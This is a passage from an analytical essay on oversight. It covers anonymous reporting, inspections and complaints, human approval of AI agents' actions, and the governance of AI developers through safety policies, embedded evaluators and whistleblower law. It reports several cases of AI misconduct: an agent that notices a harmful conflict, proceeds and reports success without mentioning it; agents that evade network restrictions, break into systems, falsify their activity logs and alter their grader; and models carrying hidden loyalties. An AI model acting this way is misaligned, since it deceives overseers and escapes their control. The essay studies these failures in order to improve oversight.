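Reports of threats rose by 45%, of physical harassment by 290% and of sexual harassment by 271%. Neither of the other two methods had a clear effect on its own.

Confusion doesn't seem to explain the results. About 9% of the workers who heard the explanation got at least one question about it wrong, but when Boudreau and colleagues counted those workers' answers as "no", the increases were still 3.6 to 3.8 points. They also asked everyone directly whether the supervisor had obstructed a request for leave. The two groups gave similar answers, so the explanation apparently hadn't just made workers more willing to complain about everything.

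In most teams with a victim, only one was willing to say so. The estimates cover about seven surveyed workers per team, so they may miss others, but requiring a second accuser would still exclude most cases. A ruler would make the same mistake by dismissing a censor's charge because no colleague supported it.

The experiment supports the idea that people speak more freely when a record doesn't prove they complained. It did not test whether investigating supervisors at random would stop retaliation or reduce harassment. The method also can't establish that a particular supervisor is guilty. If 26% of the records say "yes" and the true rate is 7.5%, fewer than a third of the recorded complaints are real, which may justify a closer look at a team but not a punishment. Workers also had to believe that the institute would change answers as promised. An official who had seen Heshen read copies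 of secret reports would have had little reason to trust such a promise.

*Misconduct in Organizations* (Sarnoff and Sayed, 2025) shows that safer reporting can also lead managers to switch to harmful acts that employees don't want to report, which can leave the employees worse off.

### Inspections, complaints and volume

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) compares two ways for the US Congress to supervise government agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress looks for problems itself, for example by reading documents, commissioning scientific studies, observing work in the field and holding hearings (MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes). In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress gives citizens and interest groups ways to watch the agencies and complain. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress prefers fire alarms, which leave much of the work to others.

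Routine inspection weakens gradually as government grows. Inspectors who can examine 500 decisions a year cover 10% of 5,000 decisions but only 1% of 50,000. A dishonest official is then much less likely to get caught, but if the inspectors choose decisions at random, they can still estimate how common dishonesty is.

Complaints can overwhelm an office more suddenly, because it doesn't control how many arrive. An office that can settle 100 complaints a month but receives 110 will be 120 behind after a year, and the backlog will keep growing until the office works faster or people give up. Provincial courts already behind with their ordinary work faced this problem when the Jiaqing emperor opened capital appeals in 1799. An official who wanted to keep a serious accusation from being noticed could also submit a hundred trivial ones.

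False alarms make this worse. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, US police responded to about 36 million alarm activations in 2002, at a cost of $1.8 billion, or about $50 each. Most came from burglar alarms, and nearly all of those were false.

An office can reduce the number of complaints by making them harder to file. This also makes each complaint more believable, since few people would walk to Beijing over a minor loss. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Learning from Oversight*, treat the difficulty of raising an alarm as one factor in how much a legislature learns. But the same difficulty keeps out poor people with serious grievances. If the office hires a clerk to sort the complaints instead, the clerk becomes a gatekeeper.

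Complaints can also distort decisions when few are made. Prendergast (2003) points out in *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* that officials may give people what they ask for just to avoid a complaint. Someone who receives a benefit they don't deserve has no reason to report it. Lohmann and Hopenhayn (1998) argue more generally in *Delegation and the Regulation of Risk* that simple alarm signals lead to biased and inconsistent decisions when the subject is complicated.

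The choice of investigator also matters. *Selection and Oversight in the Public Sector* uses the example of the Los Angeles police to argue that internal overseers tend to be biased against the public, while external ones make officials worry too much about being investigated. Yang Naiwu's appeals met with the bias of internal overseers, and the officials in Beijing who forwarded even trivial appeals showed signs of excessive worry.

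The retaliation model gives a strong reason to use inspections and complaints together. Routine inspections give complainants cover because they are investigations that no complaint prompted, and inspectors learn from complaints about problems that a small sample would miss. An inspection protects a complainant only if it looks the same from outside as an investigation prompted by a complaint. Kangxi's secret informants could have helped protect his censors in this way if he had used their reports to open inquiries into officials whom no censor had accused.

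### Rulers who would rather not know

Many rulers didn't want the truth, though these models mostly assume that the principal wants it and has trouble getting it. Kangxi avoided a full inquiry into Mingzhu that would have embarrassed the emperor too, and Qianlong treated the charge against Heshen's steward as the accuser's mistake. In Tirole's terms, a ruler who punishes unwelcome news makes the reward for reporting negative, so a favourite can keep people silent without bribing them. Better reporting channels won't help much until the ruler changes or somebody else gains the power to act on the reports.

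The models also leave out legitimacy, the belief that someone has the right to give an order. Rewards and threats would explain little about why the Donglin prisoners gave themselves up even though crowds supported them, why Norwegians accepted a break with their king that rested on a doubtful legal argument, or why French troops changed sides in 1830.

Legitimacy also affects whether random investigations work. Officials may accept a regular audit that applies to everyone, including the ruler's friends. If the ruler investigates officials at random and refuses to explain why, they may see it as persecution and help each other hide evidence.

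## How carefully people check what AI asks them to approve

Someone who uses an AI agent usually wants to know what it is about to do, unlike a ruler who would rather not hear bad news. An agent takes a goal in plain language, works out the steps and carries them out with other software, so it can edit files, send messages or spend money. Before taking a step with outside consequences, many agents propose it, often with a short summary of the reasons, and wait for a person to accept or refuse. This makes the user a sign-off holder, whose approval works much like a countersignature. But a minister can have a department examine a decree before signing it, while the user may have only a line or two of text to go on and dozens or hundreds of requests a day.

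### What the approver sees

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to reconcile some invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. The agent copies the full invoice rows into a file and later asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The request looks fine because the user chose this auditor and the file has an ordinary name. Only someone who knows what went into the file can tell that sending it breaks the instruction.

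Many prompts reveal even less. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 incident reports, counts 31 in which the user had to approve a command without any description of what it would do to the files. To avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session, users in 80 of the reports, including a few of those 31, had let the agent act without asking.

A user can also read the agent's own report, but it may leave out the most important fact. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents on tasks in which something on an earlier screen made the final step harmful, such as booking an MRI scan for a patient with a pacemaker. In 76–87% of its harmful runs, an agent called DeepSeek-1017 wrote down the conflict as it worked, confirmed the step anyway, and reported success to the user without mentioning it. The Tianqi emperor was similarly uninformed when a eunuch read him Yang Lian's accusation and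 left out the worst parts. The eunuch did so on purpose, though an agent may not have any such intent.

The full record of an agent's work usually exists, but few people could read it all. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes five cooperating agents that exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Checking only the answer is not enough either. In a biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, an agent that had to calculate the average speed of a group of fruit flies used the speed of a single fly, which happened to be close enough to the average for the answer to pass. The researchers found the mistake only when they went through the steps. Similarly, the Shandong treasury would have passed inspection in 1782 if Qian Feng had counted the ingots without looking at them.

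Passi and Singh consider an agent's explanation of its own actions a poor substitute for an audit. The AI company Anthropic took the same view when it built an automated check for its coding agent, Claude Code. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the check, itself an AI model, receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but none of the agent's explanations. The engineers withheld these to keep the agent from talking the check into a bad decision. When they included the explanations and the results of earlier steps, the check became worse at catching agents that had exceeded their instructions.

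### Ninety-seven per cent

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so this rate does not prove that users are careless. A trial described on the same page is better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for what they understood to be a coding study, and partway through each session the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command was blocked by 143 testers (13.6%), while an automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

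Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it published these figures to explain why it was making the automated check the default for most of its subscribers. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and nothing they approved could do any damage. A developer whose company's database was at stake would probably check more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, and real mistakes are often less obvious than the commands in the trial.

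Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison is weaker, since users had chosen their own settings and an AI model graded the harm, but the difference is in the same direction. However, an earlier version of the automated check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped, and Anthropic warned then that the check could not replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

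Even with a second reviewer, most dangerous commands would get through. If two reviewers each had a 13.6% chance of blocking a dangerous command and decided independently, together they would block about 25%. Matching the automated check would take sixteen such reviewers. Real reviewers would do worse, because people who read the same uninformative prompt tend to make the same mistake.

Even a person and a machine may miss the same things. The automated check blocked 937 of the dangerous commands and let 116 through. The testers blocked six of those 116, so adding a tester to the check would have raised the total blocked to 943. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the machine's, they would have blocked about sixteen. These numbers are small, but they suggest that some commands were hard for both to recognise.

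### Approval fatigue

The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each session contained one such command, so these figures may partly compare different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked through quickly from the start. Still, the drop fits "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention when they have to approve many prompts in a row.

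In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that the damage lasts beyond the session. People who hand their work to an agent get less practice at it, so they become worse at judging whether the agent has done it well. They quote Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 point about automation, that the more a machine can do, the less prepared its operator is for the rare occasion when it fails. They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers use people's approvals to train and evaluate AI systems, so if tired users approve whatever is confident and easy to skim, the systems may learn to produce more of it.

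The loss of attention is better supported than the rest of this argument. The feedback loop is a prediction, and much of the evidence for lasting loss of skill comes from early studies and self-reports. In medicine, the most closely studied field, the review *Augmentation or erosion?* finds limited evidence that relying on AI can impair performance, and says this evidence does not establish how common or lasting the harm is in routine practice.

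A search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions partway through a plan. Mitchell and colleagues draw this distinction in reply to those who expect the problem to fade as users adapt, as they did to search engines. People do adapt, but partly by checking less. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them from Microsoft, the researchers' own company. The developers aimed for oversight that was "efficient, not perfect", and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the agent's code was correct. This shortcut is sensible under a deadline, but it means relying on the tests instead of the agent.

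### Doctors with a failing assistant

People also defer to AI when they are examining each case, so tiredness is only part of the problem. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, npj Digital Medicine, November 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students. Each listened to 40 recordings of heartbeats and classified them as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system. The researchers told them that the system had been 96% accurate in earlier tests, but had edited its advice so that it was right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

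The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, when guessing would have given 50%. The AI was right 90% of the time in the first block, so they would have done better then by accepting all of its advice. They rejected some good advice early on and accepted a lot of bad advice later. Only six mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when the researchers asked directly about changes.

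Half of the participants had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this method to stop people from anchoring on the machine's answer, but in the last block this group scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. With 24 people in each group, this is weak evidence that the method does harm. But the group's first answers were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning, so they had formed better judgments and then abandoned some of them. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the 96% figure may have led people to doubt themselves before they doubted the AI.

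Conditions in the experiment were harder than in most clinics. The participants had no patient in front of them and little other information, and a real system would rarely go from excellent to always wrong within 40 cases. In the last block, the pictures of the heartbeats also came from different recordings than the sounds, which may have confused the participants.

However, other experiments have found similar deference. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 physicians. Those who received sound AI advice scored 84.9% on average and those who received some flawed advice scored 73.3%, although all had been trained to use AI. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) had physicians treat fictitious patients whom an AI system had sorted wrongly. The physicians struggled to learn from the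 treatment results that the sorting was wrong.

### Fewer decisions, better evidence

One reply is that these people had an impossible job, and would review properly if they had fewer, larger decisions and information that did not come from the AI. The behavior of Claude Code's users supports the point about fewer, larger decisions, since they reject only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the agent's plans. Developers in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) also concentrated their supervision on the plan so that they would have less to supervise later. But in *When Should Users Check?* (2025), seven of eight participants disliked having to confirm only at the end, though one said that doing the task without an agent would be easier than checking every step.

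But a user may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the 39% does not measure how well people spot danger. Approving a good plan also doesn't ensure that the agent follows it. The plan to reconcile the invoices and send the totals was fine, but the agent went wrong while carrying it out.

Reducing the number of prompts does not necessarily make people stricter about the rest. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people supervise a simulated agent through 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the assigned task, such as reading the user's private messages or posting publicly that the user was travelling. The three groups differed in who decided what to ask about:

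- **Every action.** People answered 18 prompts and approved 40% of the excess actions.
- **An AI model chose.** People answered 10 prompts and approved 46% of the excess actions.
- **The user's own rules.** People first decided whether the agent could always, never or only with permission do things like spend money or delete files. They then answered 11 prompts on average, and approved 67% of the excess actions they saw.

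The people who wrote rules chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, which mostly postponed the decision. They felt about as much in control as everyone else, perhaps because setting rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risk. Yan recruited some of this group later, without random assignment, and a few excess actions, such as buying travel insurance for $12, may have been welcome. Even so, nothing here suggests that people who get ten prompts check each one more carefully than people who get eighteen.

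The case for independent information is stronger. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Four groups saw different amounts of evidence, and the record of earlier steps came from a separate monitor that ignored the agent's own account:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
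| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to explain the result of approving | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. The further gain from arranging them better could be due to chance. The user's original instructions probably matter a good deal, because the reviewer can compare them with what the agent is about to do.

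Even the best-informed group approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests and refused 14% of the harmless ones. It also took twice as long over each decision as the group given only a short description. Unsafe requests are much rarer in ordinary work than in this experiment. If one request in a hundred were unsafe, reviewers with these error rates would refuse about 18 harmless requests for every unsafe one they stopped. They would soon notice that their refusals were nearly always mistakes, and might go back to approving everything.

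This is a good reason to let an automated check handle routine actions and save people's attention for a few decisions they have the time and evidence to judge. It is reasonable to hope this arrangement works, but none of these experiments tested all of it with experienced reviewers and real consequences. An organisation that tries it can measure whether it works by planting known errors among the requests and counting how many the reviewers catch, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest. A reviewer who misses most of them needs a rest, more training or better information, and the organisation could not learn this from the approval rate alone.

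## Who checks the people who approve AI systems

An organisation can test a tired reviewer by planting errors among the requests, but nobody is likely to plant errors in the papers that reach its chief executive. Yet people at the top approve much more than single commands, including whether to train a new model, release it to the public or let it work unsupervised inside the company.

### Who decides

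The leading developers follow safety frameworks they wrote themselves. Anthropic published the first in 2023, and eleven other companies had adopted similar ones by early 2026, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

Under the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in July 2026, staff experts write a report every three to six months on the risks of the company's models, and colleagues comment on it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether development and release can go ahead. Afterwards they inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. The board and the trust must approve the report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies'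 AI poses much of the risk anyway.

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework gives the final decision to the chief executive or someone the chief executive picks. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which the chief executive can reject, and the board can reverse the decision. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework leaves approval to the company's internal governance bodies and does not name a person responsible for it.

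Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI can object, but only the board could overrule a determined chief executive. OpenAI's directors went further in November 2023 and dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. Like Oscar II in 1905, the board had the legal power but could not find people willing to carry on under someone else.

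### What a few people could do with AI

People who approve AI systems could also misuse their position. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that anyone trying to seize power has always needed help from many people, such as soldiers and officials, who could refuse. If AI systems could do that work, a handful of people might be able to seize power without that help. A leader could have AI systems built to obey him personally, or hide a loyalty to himself in a model that the rest of the government then relies on. He could also keep the strongest systems for himself, to plan strategy, design weapons or break into computers.

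LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* applies similar reasoning to the US president, whose soldiers and civil servants have values and interests of their own. If AI replaced them, the kind of resistance that stopped the July Ordinances of 1830 would be lost. The paper proposes giving Congress a say over major uses of AI in government, much as the Senate has over senior appointments.

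These scenarios assume AI systems that can reliably replace large numbers of skilled people. A company's leaders would also need electricity, chips and a government that remained unaware of their plans, and rival companies would have similar models. These obstacles are significant, but they weaken if one developer gets far ahead of the others. A hidden loyalty in a model would also have to pass the company's training reviews and release tests, so a person who controlled those approvals and the evidence behind them would be well placed to get it through.

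Anthropic's policy recommends that the whole industry adopt controls strict enough to stop even a chief executive from bypassing a company's rules on internal use of its most capable models. However, Anthropic does not commit to achieving this alone.

### Second signatures

Anthropic's requirement that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide together looks a lot like countersignature. It works only if the officer can refuse. The policy describes the officer as a designated member of staff, but it sets no rule for disagreements between the two and gives the officer no protection against dismissal. If the chief executive can appoint someone else, the officer is about as independent as a chancellor in Weimar Germany. The officer also interprets the policy and is one of the people who receive reports that somebody has broken it.

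Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could require the board's approval before it deploys models above a certain level of capability. This would add a signer whom the chief executive can't dismiss. But directors would still learn about the model mainly from a report that the chief executive and the officer had approved, so the board's approval would do more to authenticate the decision than to add information about the model.

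Dual approval is easier to apply to narrow requests. Anthropic's (2026) change log includes an October 2024 plan for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model elsewhere. Under the plan, an employee who needed access would have to give a reason and get a colleague's approval, and the access would be temporary. Checking whether the reason makes sense is a far smaller job for the colleague than judging whether a new model is safe.

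The EU's AI Act has a second-signature rule for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on a street camera with a database. Under Article 14, nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. The rule was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to December 2027 at the latest.

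The word "separately" is the best part of the rule, because a second person who knows that the first has agreed may barely look. But both people still see the same blurred picture and the same suggestion from the machine, and the evidence on approval rates gives little reason to expect their mistakes to be independent. The rule also does not apply to police, migration, border control or asylum work where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A wrong match in these fields can lead to an arrest or deportation, so this large exemption, like the Prussian army's, covers some of the decisions that most need a second signature.

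### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give outside evaluators lasting access to the company, similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains models. Sam Altman promised to do the same at OpenAI.

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, since a model can do serious harm inside the company long before the public gets it. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it hopes to become an embedded evaluator, but recent events support the argument. Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal training and tests got round network restrictions and broke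 into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) notes that engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand what it meant until an audit in July.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had begun to receive this access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees got company equipment and a workspace.

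**Who pays the evaluators?** *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR took no money for its first large assessment, though Anthropic let it use AI models free of charge. Anthropic pays a second evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Anthropic itself considers pooled or government funding better. Accenture has many other clients and could survive losing Anthropic. But it also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it might hesitate to publish a report that scared them off.

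METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on eleven weeks of work by the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on computing power, staffing and AI use. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version, and the report discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

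Anthropic's stated reason for the cuts was to avoid helping other developers go faster. This is a fair reason, since publishing methods for speeding up AI research could make the danger worse. METR was free to state its overall conclusions about risk and to list what was missing, so readers at least know about the cuts. But they cannot judge METR's reasoning for themselves. A public agency that saw the full evidence could judge it for them without revealing anything to competitors.

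METR used its freedom to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A developer may be slow to reach that conclusion about its own models. Williams and Freund explain that under Anthropic's older policy, crossing a threshold would have triggered very expensive precautions or even a pause, which gave the company a reason not to declare that a threshold had been crossed.

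Evaluators such as METR have no power to stop AI companies. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because Anthropic could take back any authority METR has. Gyges also cites METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of those employees. Gyges is right about METR's authority, but an evaluator that publicly contradicts the company about a threshold is doing more than Gyges expected.

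Amodei compared the new evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that his plan lacks three features of bank supervision. The bank does not control the supervisor's pay. The supervisor has a known series of steps, from a question to a warning to an order. At the last step, the supervisor can act, for instance by freezing a product or blocking a dividend. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that even these features do not guarantee success. The Swiss regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had worried about it for years, but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

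Developers disagree about whether outsiders should be able to block the release of a model. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) compared two proposals from June 2026. Under OpenAI's proposal, the outside evaluator could not block a release. Anthropic's, published eight days later, would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests, much as an aviation authority can ground an aircraft.

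*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. The government could block dangerous training, and companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. METR published its review of the July models on 5 November, 113 days after the date it covered. At that pace, even a 90-day wait would end before the evaluators reported, though a narrower review could be quicker.

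### Reports that go around the boss

Employees often notice a problem before any inspector does. Anthropic's policy lets staff report suspected breaches anonymously and choose who receives the report. One option must be an executive who does not work under the Responsible Scaling Officer, and if the report concerns the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board also gets a quarterly summary of all such reports. This is a good design for complaints about the officer, but the policy has no matching rule for complaints about the chief executive, to whom the other executives presumably answer.

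Anthropic must also share the full text of each risk report with at least 200 employees. Until July 2026, the policy required sharing it with all staff who had regular clearance. The change helps keep secrets, but fewer people could now notice if the public version were misleading. It also makes anyone who complains easier to identify, although picking out one person among 200 is still hard.

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It forbids developers from punishing certain employees for warning the state's attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel, send the complainant monthly updates and pass the reports to directors and senior officers every quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director, that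 person does not receive it through this process, which directly addresses the weakness that Heshen exploited.

SB 53's main limitation is that it protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer on another team who happens to find a hidden loyalty in a model may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 probably doesn't protect embedded evaluators either, because they work for someone other than the developer.

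In November 2025 the European Commission opened an online tool for reporting breaches of the AI Act directly to its AI Office. People can stay anonymous and still exchange messages with the officials handling the case. Bypassing the company is the surest way to keep a report from the person it concerns. But the EU's rules against retaliation are little help to an engineer in San Francisco whose employer retaliates there, and the AI Office must still decide whether the report is worth pursuing.

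### A name, a date, a number and a stop

It is easy to describe a good process and hard for outsiders to tell whether anyone follows it. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore propose that a company's account of who can say no should contain four things:

- **A decision owner.** A named person with the authority to decide, whom others can question afterwards.
- **A date.** When the arrangement started, or when it will start.
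- **A number.** Something outsiders can measure, such as how many decisions changed after someone objected.
- **A stop.** An occasion when somebody used the power to stop, or tested it while independent observers watched. A company that has never done either should admit it.

Anthropic passes some of these tests. Its policy has a clear start date and names two offices that decide, but it does not specify which is responsible for the decision if they disagree. Nor does it require the company to publish how often an objection changed a decision, though that figure would be the most useful evidence that the officer is more than a formality.

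According to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. This is stronger evidence than a promise, especially since in February Anthropic had dropped its earlier commitment to pause. But Amodei was stopping his own company, so the pause does not show that anyone could have stopped him. A pause in public releases also leaves open what the company does with the same models internally.

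The tests measure openness more than safety, because a dangerous model can still have a named approver and a known approval date. Three of the authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they would benefit if companies adopted the idea. Still, the tests take little effort, and a company can meet the first three without slowing down or revealing how its models work.

Rosenbacke and colleagues also want developers to publish how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. Suppose a developer finishes a model every 60 days and its only review team needs 90 days for each. After 360 days, the developer has finished six models but the team has reviewed only four, and the backlog, which Rosenbacke and colleagues call "review debt", keeps growing. The published figures would show when approval had started to outpace checking, but not whether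 the reviews were any good.

### Where the comparison with history breaks down

Forgery is easier to detect than it used to be. A digital signature is a code that a computer calculates from a document and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that text, so a forger like Eros would fail. Engineers can also build a log in which each entry contains a short code calculated from the one before, so that changing an old entry invalidates every later one.

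These tools protect only authentication. An assistant who has the chief executive's key is in the same position as the officers who held Henry VIII's stamp. A log is also only as reliable as whatever writes it. In the OpenAI incident, agents falsified their own activity records and altered the program that graded them. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that the record should be written by the system monitoring an agent, never by the agent itself.

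Information capture has probably become easier. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes control as a repeating loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. If sensing fails because the information is distorted or late, the other two steps can work perfectly and still produce the wrong result. An approver may have an unforgeable signature and a working way to stop the system, but not know when to use it. The paper also points out that AI can cause people to lose control without taking control itself, so an approver can lose control without anyone else gaining it.

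AI companies now produce far more evidence than a chief executive or a board can read, and AI summaries are the obvious way to cope. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a review of the company's risk assessment by Claude, its AI model. The review could be useful as one opinion among many, and a model can read all the appendices. It would be risky if busy people read Claude's review and skipped the rest. In its policy, Anthropic anticipates a more serious risk, in which AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment and may have manipulated the key evidence.

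*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) goes further and treats some AI systems as centres of power alongside people, states and companies, because they shape information and coordinate behaviour. The claim is about what these systems do and does not require them to be conscious. An AI system that selects what an approver reads fits the definition of a gatekeeper even if it has no aims.

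Wei Zhongxian controlled what one emperor heard, but a single AI model could prepare summaries for the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the outside evaluators. If it left out a fact, they could all miss it and be reassured by their agreement. METR mostly used its free access to analyse data. If it used Anthropic's models for this, as seems likely, it was examining Anthropic partly with Anthropic's own tools. Checking a sample by hand, or with another developer's model, would reduce the problem, although Anthropic may not want its secrets on a rival's computers.

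In other ways a modern approver is easier to check than a king, because a chief executive is subject to courts, legislatures and regulators that the company did not create. But nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, whereas Charles X could withdraw his ordinances. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that their historical examples come from slower activities, mostly within one country, whose mistakes people could usually undo.

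### The case against more vetoes

Each additional person who can block a decision also delays good ones. A delayed model may be safer than the one it would replace, or contain an urgent repair. A developer that waits for approval may also fall behind one that doesn't. Anthropic gave this as its main reason for dropping the commitment to pause. Williams and Freund think the problem is real, but they also think publishing a worrying risk report will put less pressure on other companies and governments than a pause would have.

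More signatures can make it harder to say who decided. If a release needs approval from two executives, a safety group, a board and an evaluator, each can blame the other four when something goes wrong. But if one person must answer for everything, fear of blame might lead them to refuse anything unusual, like the surgeons Rosenbacke and colleagues mention who keep their death rates low by turning away the sickest patients. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore judge approvers on whether they disclosed the evidence and answered warnings in writing, not on whether the decision turned out well.

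The holder of a new veto may also become a gatekeeper. An evaluator who can halt a release worth billions can ask for favours or share the outlook of a former employer. A government that can block every private model could exempt its own, which would create the exclusive access that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear. Large companies can afford approvals more easily than small ones, so they may support rules that keep competitors out.

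Rosenbacke and colleagues answer some of this by limiting what a supervisor can stop to very large training runs, the release of very capable models, and agents working outside a closed test environment. An emergency stop would expire quickly unless an independent body extended it, and the company could appeal. The power would take effect only after enough developers had agreed to it, so none would be bound before the others. The proposal deals with delay better than with gatekeepers, because somebody still has to appoint the person who can order a stop. Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that there is "no last checker". They would have the independent body publish its own funding, decisions and mistakes, and would close the body if nobody used it.
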